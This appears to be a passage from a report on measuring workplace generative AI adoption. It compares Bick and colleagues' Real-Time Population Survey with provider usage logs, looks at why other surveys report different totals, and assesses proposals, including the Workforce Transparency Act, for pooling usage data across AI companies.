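Bick and colleagues have run the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) since 2020. They copy many of its questions from the Current Population Survey, the US government's main labour survey, so they can check their results against official ones. Their figures on tasks come from four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64.

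Employed respondents first type in their job titles. Software suggests matches from more than 40,000 titles, and about 40 percent of workers pick one. The others see the five occupations that best fit their title and industry. About 4 percent of workers reject all five, and Bick and colleagues drop them from the sample.

The respondent then sees the ten most important activities for her occupation. They come from O*NET's 2,040 detailed work activities, which are shorter and easier to read than its tasks. She ticks the ones she does in her job and, if she uses generative AI at work, the ones it regularly helps her with.

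From these answers, Bick and colleagues calculate each task's adoption rate, which takes account of people who do the task without AI.

Survey answers are fairly consistent over time. Each activity's share of all reported work in November 2025 correlates at about 0.98 with its share in each of the other waves. Adoption rates by task correlate at 0.73 to 0.76. People therefore can't be answering at random, although they could be misunderstanding a question in the same way every time.

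### AI use is widespread but rarely universal

In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI for their jobs, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation in six. Two in five detailed tasks have an adoption rate above 20 percent, and the highest rate is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

An occupation can have a higher AI adoption rate than any of its tasks. Suppose everyone in an occupation does the same four tasks, and a different quarter of the workers use AI for each one. Every worker uses AI, but each task has an adoption rate of only 25 percent. This is roughly how 87 percent of computer and information research scientists can use AI when no single task has an adoption rate close to that.

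The survey and the logs agree about some occupations but not others. Computer programmers have the highest score on Anthropic's observed exposure measure, and according to the survey, 81 percent of them use AI at work. Customer service representatives have the second-highest score, but only 30 percent of them use AI at work, which is below the average for all workers.

Both results for customer service could be correct. An automated system that answers a company's customers through the API can raise the occupation's exposure score even if the human agents never use AI. A survey of workers misses this kind of use because no worker types the prompts.

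Predictions of what AI can do only partly explain who uses it. Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with actual use, and the best one accounted for 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations. Based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, Bick and colleagues would expect 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks to use AI, but only 8 percent do. They suggest that clerical workers may have limited technical skills or face rules about confidential data.

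A worker's detailed occupation accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in whether they use AI at work, so even a perfectly accurate score for each occupation would leave most differences between individuals unexplained.

### How closely the survey matches the logs

To compare the survey with the logs, Bick and colleagues count each task for which each worker uses AI, so someone who uses it for three tasks adds three to the total. Each activity's share of that total is the survey's equivalent of a task share. The table gives the correlation between these shares and the shares in each company's log.

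| Log | Shares, 332 activities | Ranks, 332 activities | Shares, 37 categories | Shares, 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

For individual activities, the survey's shares explain about 12 percent of the variation in Claude's log and about 1 percent in each of the other two. Merging the activities into broader categories raises the correlation considerably for ChatGPT and Claude, but even the highest correlation, 0.58, leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained.

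Claude's log matches the survey most closely, even though far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. The match is probably closer because Claude's largest activity, system design, is also fairly common in the survey, while ChatGPT's largest, editing, is less common there than the average activity. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that Claude's users are more typical of the workforce.

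AI use is also spread more evenly across activities in the survey than in the logs. The ten largest activities account for 22 percent of use in the survey, compared with 46 to 61 percent in the logs. Bick and colleagues attribute this mainly to classifiers that put too many chats under generic labels. The survey's counting method must also contribute, because it counts a task the same whether someone uses AI for it once a week or 200 times.

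Task shares from logs could therefore differ from the survey's even if researchers had every company's logs and perfect labels, so a low correlation with the survey is not a measure of selection bias.

### Why adoption rates matter for productivity

In Bick and colleagues' model, AI's effect on the productivity of the whole economy is a sum over tasks:

*productivity gain = sum of (task's share of all work × adoption rate × gain when AI is used)*

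The first two terms, multiplied together, give the amount of AI-assisted work on a task. Dividing that by the total amount of AI-assisted work gives the task's share in an ideal log, provided that every task takes the same number of chats. This is why the gain can also be calculated from task shares and the overall adoption rate:

*productivity gain = overall adoption rate × average gain, weighted by task shares in the log*

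A log supplies only the weights. In the invented example below, two countries do the same mix of work and get the same benefit from AI on each task.

| | Share of all work | Gain when AI is used | Adoption in country A | Adoption in country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 50% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Analysing data | 20% | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Manual work | 30% | None | 0% | 0% |
| All work | 100% | | 10% | 24% |

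In both countries, half of AI-assisted work is drafting and half is data analysis, so the logs would show identical task shares. The average gain is also 30 percent in both, but productivity rises by 3 percent in country A (0.10 × 0.30) and by 7.2 percent in country B (0.24 × 0.30).

The overall adoption rate in the formula is the share of work that AI helps with, not the share of workers who use it. About 45 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in May 2026, but Bick and colleagues' distribution of adoption rates implies that AI helps with only about 20 percent of the tasks that workers do. An economist who put 45 percent into the formula would more than double the estimated gain.

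AI's share of work is smaller still when measured by time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the survey's estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of work hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of work hours. If AI helps with 20 percent of tasks, that is a saving of about 11 percent per assisted task. The estimate of time saved depends on workers' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

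### Why surveys report different totals

Other national surveys ask about AI at work in different ways. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that the RPS asks a yes-or-no question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) gives the results from 23,717 employees in February.

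Verasight's *Four in ten Americans say they don't use AI at work* reports a 2025 poll about specific work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes the research organisation's July survey of 1,106 employed adults with the pollster Ipsos.

| Survey | Date | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July to August 2025 | At least one task at work | 60% |
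| Pew, as cited by Epoch AI | Reported October 2025 | Using AI on the job | About 20% |
| RPS | November 2025 | Using generative AI for one's job | 41% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | At least a few times a year | 50% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | At least a few times a week | 28% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | Daily | 13% |
| RPS | May 2026 | Using generative AI for one's job | 45% |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | At least partly for work in the past seven days | 43% before weighting |

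Pew's figure of 20 percent and Verasight's of 60 percent were published within a few months of each other, and the gap between them is far larger than half a year of growth in the RPS. A list of specific tasks may remind people of uses they would forget if asked a general question. The required frequency of use also matters. Within a single Gallup sample, raising it lowers the figure from 50 to 13 percent.

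Following one survey over time is therefore safer than comparing totals from several. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) reported in October that the weekly figure was still 28 percent in a two-year study by Gallup and two other organisations. More intensive use may be growing faster. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August.

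The U.S. Census Bureau has begun to ask similar questions. Its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) draws on a household survey from March. Among people who use AI at work, 26 percent of those under 50 and 20 percent of older users had used it every day of the previous week. About a third of those who had used it that week said they completed tasks one to two hours faster.

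Lindenlaub and colleagues linked a representative 2024 survey of workers in Germany to administrative records. According to Bick and colleagues, the German study also found that exposure scores only moderately predict which occupations use AI. Administrative records can reduce errors in data such as pay and occupation, but respondents still have to report their own AI use, and the study measures adoption by occupation rather than by task.

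Surveys may agree more closely about particular tasks than about overall use. In Epoch AI's July survey, 57 percent of workers who design computer systems or software used AI for that work, and the figure in the RPS was 52 percent for a very similar activity. Epoch AI asked everyone about the same ten tasks, rather than choosing a list for each occupation. Adoption was lowest for maintaining records, at 25 percent.

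### Which provider people use, and for what

To measure selection directly, researchers need to know which provider each person uses for each purpose, but most large surveys have separate questions about providers and purposes. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* shows that 44 percent of US adults ever use ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot and 6 percent Claude. Claude use is highest among people under 30 and Copilot use among those aged 30 to 49, so Claude and Copilot logs probably describe people at different stages of their careers.

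In a March 2026 survey, also for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which services they had used in the past week and, separately, whether they had ever used AI for things like writing or technical work. If someone used both ChatGPT and Claude and had done technical work with AI, their answers don't show which one they used for it.

In the same questionnaire, 33 percent of the people who used AI for work used only a service that their employer paid for or provided, and another 11 percent used both that and a personal one. Logs that cover only personal accounts will generally miss the first group entirely and some of the second group's use.

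Data from a single channel can miss much of a product's use. When Ipsos asked Copilot users how they had accessed it, 61 percent mentioned features built into another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel. Microsoft's published study of consumer conversations doesn't cover this use.

Zou's survey, which asked people for their main platform for each of six kinds of task, remains the most direct evidence on which providers people use for which purposes. The payments news site PYMNTS makes a simpler distinction, between work and personal use. Its *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* reports that 78 percent of workers whose employer provides or requires an AI platform also use that platform for personal tasks.

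PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* compares people who encounter a platform at work with people who only use it personally. It attributes 10 percentage points of extra personal use to work for Copilot, 9 for Gemini and Claude, and 4 for ChatGPT. This suggests that an employer's contract can also change the personal use a provider sees. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, so the workplace may not explain the whole gap.

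General surveys also reach few users of the smaller providers. In three polls in March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that 3.0 to 4.4 percent of US adults had used Claude in the past week. At 3 percent, a survey of 2,000 adults would include about 60 Claude users. If half of them used it mainly for code, the margin of error for that share would be about 13 percentage points, before accounting for weighting.

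At the same rate, a sample as large as Gallup's would include roughly 700 Claude users, enough to compare several purposes. Asking those employees which provider they use for each kind of task would add a lot to what is known about selection.

### What people forget or fail to notice

Few studies have compared what people report about their AI use with records of that use. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) surveyed 93 people and invited them to donate their ChatGPT histories. The thesis compares 24 donated histories with survey answers from 24 people who agreed to donate. To protect privacy, it doesn't link any person's answers to their own history.

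The survey and the histories roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT. Survey answers were about 2.5 sessions a week higher, but session length and activity on a typical day were similar. The two sources differed on prompt length. The share describing their typical prompt as a short paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey, while one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the histories.

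The histories also covered more kinds of task, with a median of four compared with two in the survey. Coding and translation accounted for much of the difference. People may forget brief requests, such as asking what a foreign word means. Or they may have ticked only their main uses, whereas a history includes all of them.

With 24 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 25-point difference between two percentages, so only the largest gaps are informative. The participants were also mostly young and male, and people willing to donate their chats may be unusual. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a much larger collection of ChatGPT histories, from 5,000 members of a US survey panel.

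If workers forget minor uses in the same way, the RPS will understate how many tasks AI helps with. It may still be about right on how many people use AI at all, since workers can more easily remember whether they have used it.

People can also use AI without realising it. The RPS defines generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, but a respondent who accepts a suggested sentence in an email program may not think of it as AI. Bick and colleagues therefore call their estimates a lower bound. That would be true if unnoticed use were the only error, but some people may also exaggerate their use or tick boxes carelessly.

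Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a follow-up question about AI products built into other services. Of the Gemini users who answered it, 47 percent had seen an AI summary at the top of ordinary Google search results, and 39 percent had typed a question into Gemini's own website or app (respondents could choose more than one answer). Whether a survey counts the summaries as AI use could therefore considerably change how popular Gemini appears.

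Careless answers are easier to detect. In its October 2026 poll, Epoch AI included a made-up AI service in its lists, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it. The RPS excludes people who finish in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers.

### Who answers, and about which tasks

The RPS recruits respondents from an online panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics. Members join online and receive roughly $1.65 to $2.75 for completing the survey. They may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and occupation. Bick and colleagues weight the sample to match government figures on hundreds of categories, but weighting can't correct for a difference in comfort with technology that nobody has measured.

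Some evidence suggests that the resulting error is modest. The RPS's results are close to those of official surveys on matters it wasn't designed to match, such as working hours and working from home. Its figures for ChatGPT use also agree with those of a Pew survey that recruited people from randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access. The July Ipsos survey also uses a panel recruited from addresses, and its estimate of AI use at work, 43 percent, is close to the RPS's 45 percent, though the questions differed.

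Small samples are a bigger problem for individual tasks. The four waves contain about 55,600 answers on whether a worker uses AI for a particular task, an average of only 27 for each of O*NET's detailed activities. Bick and colleagues require at least 20 answers for their rankings. With 20 answers and an adoption rate of 60 percent, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Even if all 20 answers are no, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

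This is a reason for caution about the most surprising results. About 61 percent of construction equipment operators say they use AI at work, three times what the exposure ratings predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more autonomy find AI easier to adopt, which may partly explain the gap. But in a long list of occupations, some of the largest gaps are likely to be large by chance. Epoch AI's July survey has the same problem, since even five very broad occupation groups have only 49 to 207 people each who use AI for work.

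Random error is much less likely to undermine the finding that no task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. It makes some estimates too high and others too low, so the highest estimate in a long list is more likely to be too high.

The list of ten activities causes a different kind of error, because the RPS collects no data on work outside it. Bick and colleagues compared the mix of tasks they showed to respondents with the mix expected from O*NET's full lists and the number of people in each occupation. The correlation was 0.88, so cutting the lists to ten doesn't greatly distort the mix. But this test assumes that O*NET's full lists are right. If a job has changed since O*NET last described it, both the full list and the shortened one could be out of date.

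The task questions also don't measure how often or how heavily people use AI. A lawyer who asks AI to improve a contract once a month and one who drafts every contract with it could tick the same box. Epoch AI's July survey also asked how much of each task AI performs. Among people who design computer systems or software, 10 percent said AI did all or nearly all of that work. For each of the other nine tasks, the figure was below 7 percent.

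### Surveys by the providers themselves

A provider can ask its users about things its logs don't show, such as what their jobs are and whether AI saves them time. Anthropic linked such a survey to Claude usage and found that people tend to think AI can do a larger share of their work than their occupation's observed exposure score suggests. Anthropic points out that not everyone does every task in an occupation, and that the survey overrepresents people who use AI more.

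Such a survey adds information about people in the log but can't cover anyone outside it. Someone who uses only ChatGPT, or no AI at all, could not have received Anthropic's invitation. The survey also leaves out light users and anyone who ignored the invitation. Women make up only 12 percent of the linked sample, which could mean that few women use Claude, that fewer of them answered, or that more of them were light users. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population.

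Weighting wouldn't solve this. Women hold about 47.5 percent of US jobs, so to match the workforce, each woman in the sample would have to count 6.6 times as much as each man. By the formula Epoch AI uses for its polls, the roughly 9,700 linked answers would then be about as precise as 4,400 equally weighted ones. The women would also still all be regular Claude users, and their answers could be quite different from those of women who tried Claude once and gave up.

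The missing people matter most for questions about whether AI is useful. In Anthropic's survey, 86 percent of respondents said AI had made them faster. People who found that it slowed them down are less likely to have remained regular users, so the survey would have missed many of them. Epoch AI, which sampled employed adults in general, found that about one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before.

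## What would data from several providers add?

Combining several companies' logs would keep the detail that surveys lack and cover more of all AI use than any one log does.

### Adding up uses instead of averaging shares

In the invented example, provider A logs 180 of the economy's 1,000 AI uses and provider B logs 580. A researcher could average the shares the two companies publish, or add up the uses from which those shares were calculated.

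| Task | True share | A's log | B's log | Average of the two shares | Both logs added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 67% | 10% | 39% | 24% |
| Writing | 40% | 22% | 48% | 35% | 42% |
| Looking things up | 40% | 11% | 41% | 26% | 34% |

Averaging the two companies' shares nearly doubles coding's share of all uses because it gives A the same weight as B, although B handles three times as many uses. To calculate the combined share, a researcher needs each company's total volume, but companies mostly publish only shares.

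Combining published samples doesn't help. If A and B each released a random sample of 100 uses, about 77 of the 200 would be for coding, which is 39 percent again. Google chose to analyse 14.65 million interactions and Anthropic chose to analyse a million conversations, so those figures don't measure either company's traffic.

Even with the right volumes, the combined log misses the 240 uses that go elsewhere, 58 percent of which are for looking things up. As a result, it understates that task by 6 percentage points, a larger error than in B's log alone. It is much more accurate on coding, because A's log overstates coding and B's understates it. If both companies had attracted programmers, the combined log would have overstated coding.

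If the researcher also knows the total amount of AI use, the pooled logs put firm limits on coding's true share. The two logs contain 180 coding uses, so the share is at least 18 percent (if none of the 240 missing uses are for coding) and at most 42 percent (if all of them are). The range would be 6 to 48 percent with B's log alone and 12 to 94 percent with A's alone. The width of the range always equals the fraction of all uses that are missing from the researcher's data.

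### What the logs must have in common

All the companies would have to count the same unit. Suppose company A counts messages and company B counts conversations, and A's coding conversations have five messages each while its others have two. A then reports 720 messages, 600 of them about coding. Adding these to B's 580 conversations gives a misleading coding share of 51 percent, although neither company miscounted.

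Pooling the data also requires one classifier for all the logs. Each company could run it on its own servers and share only the counts, without showing anyone its users' chats. Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella have already shown that one company's categories can work on another's chats. In a 2026 study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same main title as OpenAI's study), they sorted ChatGPT conversations by Anthropic's categories of work, coursework and personal use.

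The logs should cover the same dates and channels, because a missing channel can distort a comparison between countries. In Google's data, for example, Iscenko and colleagues found that work makes up a smaller share of Gemini conversations in the United States and the European Union than in much of Africa. They suggest that people in poorer countries may use AI more purposefully because mobile data is expensive. But they also note that their data exclude company subscriptions, which may be more common in rich countries.

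Companies also exclude different users from their data. OpenAI leaves out users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of training on their data. Unless every company applied the same rule, pooled data would include privacy-conscious users from some providers but not others.

Finally, researchers need volumes by country and occupation to combine the logs separately for each group. Countries are hard to identify in API data. When a server in the US runs a chatbot for customers in Mexico, Google records the requests as coming from the US. In its 2025 report on geography, Anthropic published locations for Claude.ai but not for the API.

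### Counting people and counting uses

Multi-homing makes it hard to count users across providers. If 50 people use A, 70 use B and 30 of them use both, adding the two companies' figures gives 120 users, but there are only 90 people. Their uses don't have this problem, because each chat is in only one company's log. (Someone who puts the same question to two assistants does create two uses for one piece of work.)

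Counting the same people twice can be a problem even within one company. Google estimates that 135 million to 260 million people use its AI for work. The range is probably so wide because many people use both the Gemini app and AI Mode. The lower figure is close to 14 percent of AI Mode's users alone, and the upper figure is close to 14 percent of the two products' user counts added together.

### Small occupations

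Privacy thresholds remove rare tasks from each provider's data before anyone can combine the datasets. Suppose eight beekeepers ask each of three providers about inspecting hives, and each provider discards any topic with fewer than 10 users. Beekeeping then appears in none of the published tables, so combining them can't recover it. If the providers combined their counts before applying the threshold, the topic would have 24 accounts and might be kept.

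It would survive only if enough of the accounts belonged to different people. The same eight beekeepers could be using all three providers, and the companies couldn't rule this out without matching accounts, which would itself need strong privacy protection.

Google found 143 languages in its data, but Iscenko and colleagues say the true number is higher because their thresholds also remove languages with few users.

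Pooling would also make the random noise that OpenAI adds to its counts distort them less. If four companies with similar counts each add the same amount of noise to their own tables, the combined counts are about four times as large but have only twice as much noise. Adding noise once to the combined table would avoid that doubling, but the companies would have to trust whoever combined the exact counts.

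### Partial substitutes

Until companies pool their logs, researchers need other ways to observe usage across several providers. A routing service such as OpenRouter meets most of the technical requirements because it records use of many companies' models in the same unit, with the same classifier and over the same dates. But its customers are mostly developers, so its data can't replace data from the chat apps that most people use.

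**Browsing panels** record the websites that volunteers visit. For *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used records that the company Comscore collected from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The records include all of a household's browsing on a given machine, before and after its members started using ChatGPT, and cover households that never used it. The economists inferred what people used ChatGPT for from the other sites they visited around the same time, and found that households mostly used it for productive tasks outside paid work.

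After households adopted ChatGPT, they did more leisure browsing but spent the same amount of time on productive online tasks. The economists conclude that AI made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at chores such as job hunting and planning travel, so the same chore would take 43 to 64 percent less time. That estimate depends on a model of how households divide their time.

The panel is useful for measuring selection between providers mainly because it could show how often the same households visit ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Those visits could provide rough weights for combining the companies' logs. But the study covers home computers rather than workplaces, and the data don't include smartphones, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Inferring the task from websites visited around the same time is also much less precise than reading the chat.

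**Donated chat histories** contain the full text of conversations. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect ChatGPT histories from 300 people, who also answered questions about themselves. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other companies, collecting 171,264 conversations from users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

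Adding those conversations together would show little about AI use as a whole. ChatGPT accounts for 84 percent of them, partly because the researchers recruited about 300 ChatGPT users and about 100 for each of the other products. The study also doesn't report each task's share of conversations, because it looks at how chatbots search the web. A similar study could report those shares if it collected each person's history from every assistant they use.

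Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected a larger set of 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By Anthropic's categories, 55 to 64 percent of the conversations in each country were personal, and coursework was about as common as work. Work therefore made up roughly a fifth of conversations, compared with about 46 percent on Claude.ai in February 2026.

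Using the same categories for both products removes one reason for the gap, but the products' users are still very different. The donors came from Clickworker, a site that pays for small online jobs. Two thirds were men, many were students, and a smaller share had salaried office jobs than among adults in general. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella expect the work share to be lower than it would be among office workers.

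Donated chat histories also let outsiders check a company's account of its own data. OpenAI describes a move "from asking to doing", but in the donated histories, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task didn't grow over three years, while the share in which they expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Both findings can be right, since the four countries the donations came from are only part of ChatGPT's market. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison from OpenAI's published tables.

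The biggest weakness of donations is that few people agree to them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a project in which 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers invited those donors to a follow-up, they received 425 histories, about 15 percent of the original 2,884. All the participants were also experienced survey takers who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

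Researchers can use public collections of chats without recruiting anyone. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* uses WildChat, a collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats. Like Anthropic's first study, it finds AI use concentrated in programming, the arts and science. Only 0.4 percent of occupations show AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in Anthropic's study. It also finds more use in protective services, the group that includes police and firefighters, but this reflects a labelling problem, because its method assigns translation chats to that group.

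**Workplace records** can link AI use to a person's actual job. *How Organizations Use AI* does this for ChatGPT Enterprise and also links usage to the financial accounts of public companies, but it covers only one provider. An employer that recorded the use of every AI tool on its computers could show how its staff divide their tasks between providers. Its records would still miss personal accounts, which many people use for work.

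**Business spending data**, such as card payments, can show which providers a firm pays and when it switches. They don't show tasks or free use, and providers charge different prices. At April 2025 prices, a dollar bought 2.4 times as many input tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spending data are therefore better for measuring how many firms use several providers than for weighting the providers' logs.

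### Google's correction for its own market share

A provider can correct part of the problem by itself. Gemini is more popular in some countries than in others, so Gemini chats per person are a poor guide to how much each country uses AI. Iscenko and colleagues adjust for this with data from StatCounter, a company whose tracking code on millions of websites records which chatbot a visitor came from.

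Suppose two countries each have 10 Gemini conversations per 100 people, but Gemini accounts for 40 percent of chatbot referrals in the first and 10 percent in the second. Dividing by these shares gives 25 chatbot conversations per 100 people in the first country and 100 in the second.

After this adjustment, Google finds that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person has about 0.9 percent more AI conversations per person. Anthropic had earlier reported 0.7 percent for Claude.

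The adjustment depends on strong assumptions. StatCounter tracks the Gemini app but not AI Mode, so Google assumes that where the app is less popular, AI Mode is less popular by the same proportion. StatCounter also counts clicks from chatbots to other websites, not conversations. A chatbot that often searches the web probably shows more links and so gets more clicks per conversation. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their APIs, OpenAI's model searched the web for 140 of them and Claude for 825. If the chat apps differ even half as much, referral shares could be far from the true shares of use.

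Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge these problems, call the adjusted figures a proxy, and also publish the unadjusted figures. They do not adjust the API figures, because no comparable data exist.

The method corrects the amount of AI use but not the mix of tasks. In the invented example, Provider A handles 18 percent of all uses, so dividing its counts by 0.18 gives the right total of 1,000. But the same division turns its 120 coding uses into 667 and leaves coding's share at 67 percent. To correct the mix, A would need to know its market share for each task. It handles 60 percent of coding uses, so dividing its 120 by 0.6 gives the true figure of 200.

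Google's map of work-related AI use relies on a similar simplification, that people use the same assistants for work as for everything else. In Zou's survey, 43 percent of users named different main platforms for different tasks, which suggests that this is often wrong.

### Using surveys to calibrate the logs

Surveys can add information that even pooled logs would lack, such as how many people use AI for each task. Suppose a survey finds that 2 million workers use AI for scheduling and 1 million for debugging, while the pooled logs contain 10 million scheduling chats and 20 million debugging chats a week. Dividing chats by users gives an average of 5 chats per worker a week for scheduling and 20 for debugging, a difference that neither source could show alone.

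Researchers could also take the broad totals from a survey and the detail from logs. If 30 percent of AI-assisted work in a survey involves documents, and 70 percent of the document chats in the pool are for drafting, they would estimate that drafting makes up 21 percent of AI-assisted work. This works if selection mainly affects how much document work the logs contain, rather than the share of it that is drafting.

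A usage log and a survey need to define tasks the same way before one can be calibrated to the other. Forcing ChatGPT's log to match the Real-Time Population Survey, for example, would remove from the data nearly all the editing that people do with ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues suggest that chat data may be better suited to categories based on simple activities. Earlier waves of their survey used such categories, so this kind of calibration is feasible.

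A survey could be most useful if it concentrated on the uses that the logs miss. For example, in a large economy with the same proportions as the invented example, a random sample of 100 uses outside both logs might find that 8 are for coding. Combining this with the pooled logs would give a coding share of 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for a random sample of 100 from all AI uses. In practice, researchers would have to sample people rather than uses and rely on their memories, so the advantage would be smaller.

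The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop. This may provide a better benchmark, because it would be the first federal survey to link people's AI use to a detailed record of their activities. Google already sorts its non-work conversations by the survey's categories, so researchers could compare its data directly with the survey results.

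### Proposals for sharing data

In December 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* that the US Department of Labor sign agreements with six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google. Researchers could then link the companies' usage statistics to employment, pay and hiring in each occupation. The think tank also proposed adding questions about AI to the government's main labour survey and questions about AI spending to its survey of businesses.

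The department has since begun something similar. In August 2026, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that the department had signed memorandums with many technology companies, and he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. He said the findings would be public. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the payment companies Mastercard and Ramp, and makers of workplace software such as Workday. Anthropic is not on the list. The Hub's web page doesn't specify which data each partner will share or whether the partners will use common units and categories.

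In April, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the most detailed proposal, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*. It would let AI companies and their business customers send usage data to the Department of Labor, which would publish a combined database. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to Senator Warner's office. But the bill would meet only some of the requirements for a usable data pool.

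| Requirement | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Common unit | Refers to "interactions" without defining them |
| One classifier | Non-binding guidance on formats and categories |
| Matching dates | Data at least 91 days old, with up to two years of history in the first submission |
| Same channels | Participants decide, and can't include data that their contracts protect |
| Volumes | Asks for the distribution of interactions, but not explicitly for totals |
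| Occupations | Broad categories such as writing, coding and translation |

Unless companies volunteered their totals, the department could average their shares and make the same error as in the invented example. Companies would also have aggregated the data to protect privacy before sending it, so the department probably couldn't recover data on small occupations.

Two other bills would improve the government's own data. The AI DATA Act would authorise and modernise existing labour market surveys (Senator Kelly's office, 2026). *H.R. 9381* (2026), a House bill from June, would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on AI use at work. Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

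### Privacy, secrets and contracts

Several gaps in the Workforce Transparency Act come from attempts to deal with real obstacles. The Act bars companies from submitting personal data, trade secrets or anything that would break a contract with a customer. Participation is voluntary, and federal agencies couldn't hold a company's refusal against it.

Customer contracts may be the hardest obstacle, because they are most likely to forbid sharing data on business use, which is the largest gap in the published logs. The bill would partly address this by letting business customers submit data themselves, but those that volunteer may not be typical.

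Sharing data could also raise problems under competition law. Recent figures on volumes and customers could help rivals coordinate, or show them where a competitor is weak. Sending the figures to a government agency, waiting 91 days and hiding each company's identity all reduce that risk.

However, hiding the source works poorly with few participants. If only A and B took part and the database reported 180 coding uses, A could subtract its own 120 and learn that B had 60. Hiding the source also limits research, because economists couldn't compare providers or see how much each contributed to a total.

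### The case for separate releases

The data that companies publish on their own have a great advantage over a pool because they already exist. OpenAI plans to update its Signals data every quarter and can publish a month's figures within weeks, whereas the Senate bill would require a wait of at least 91 days. The companies' releases also cover hundreds of activities or thousands of tasks, in far more detail than the bill's categories.

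A company can also use its own data series to track change among its users, if it keeps its methods and channels the same. It can follow the same accounts over time to separate changes in what people do from changes in who its users are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this with donated histories and found that conversations in which people express themselves became more common within individual users' histories as well as overall. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could run the same check on far more people.

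A pool could be worse than one provider's logs for studying trends if its members changed. If B withdrew from the hypothetical pool, coding's share would jump from 24 to 67 percent, although nobody had changed how they used AI. If the database also didn't show which companies had contributed, an economist might mistake the jump for a boom in programming.
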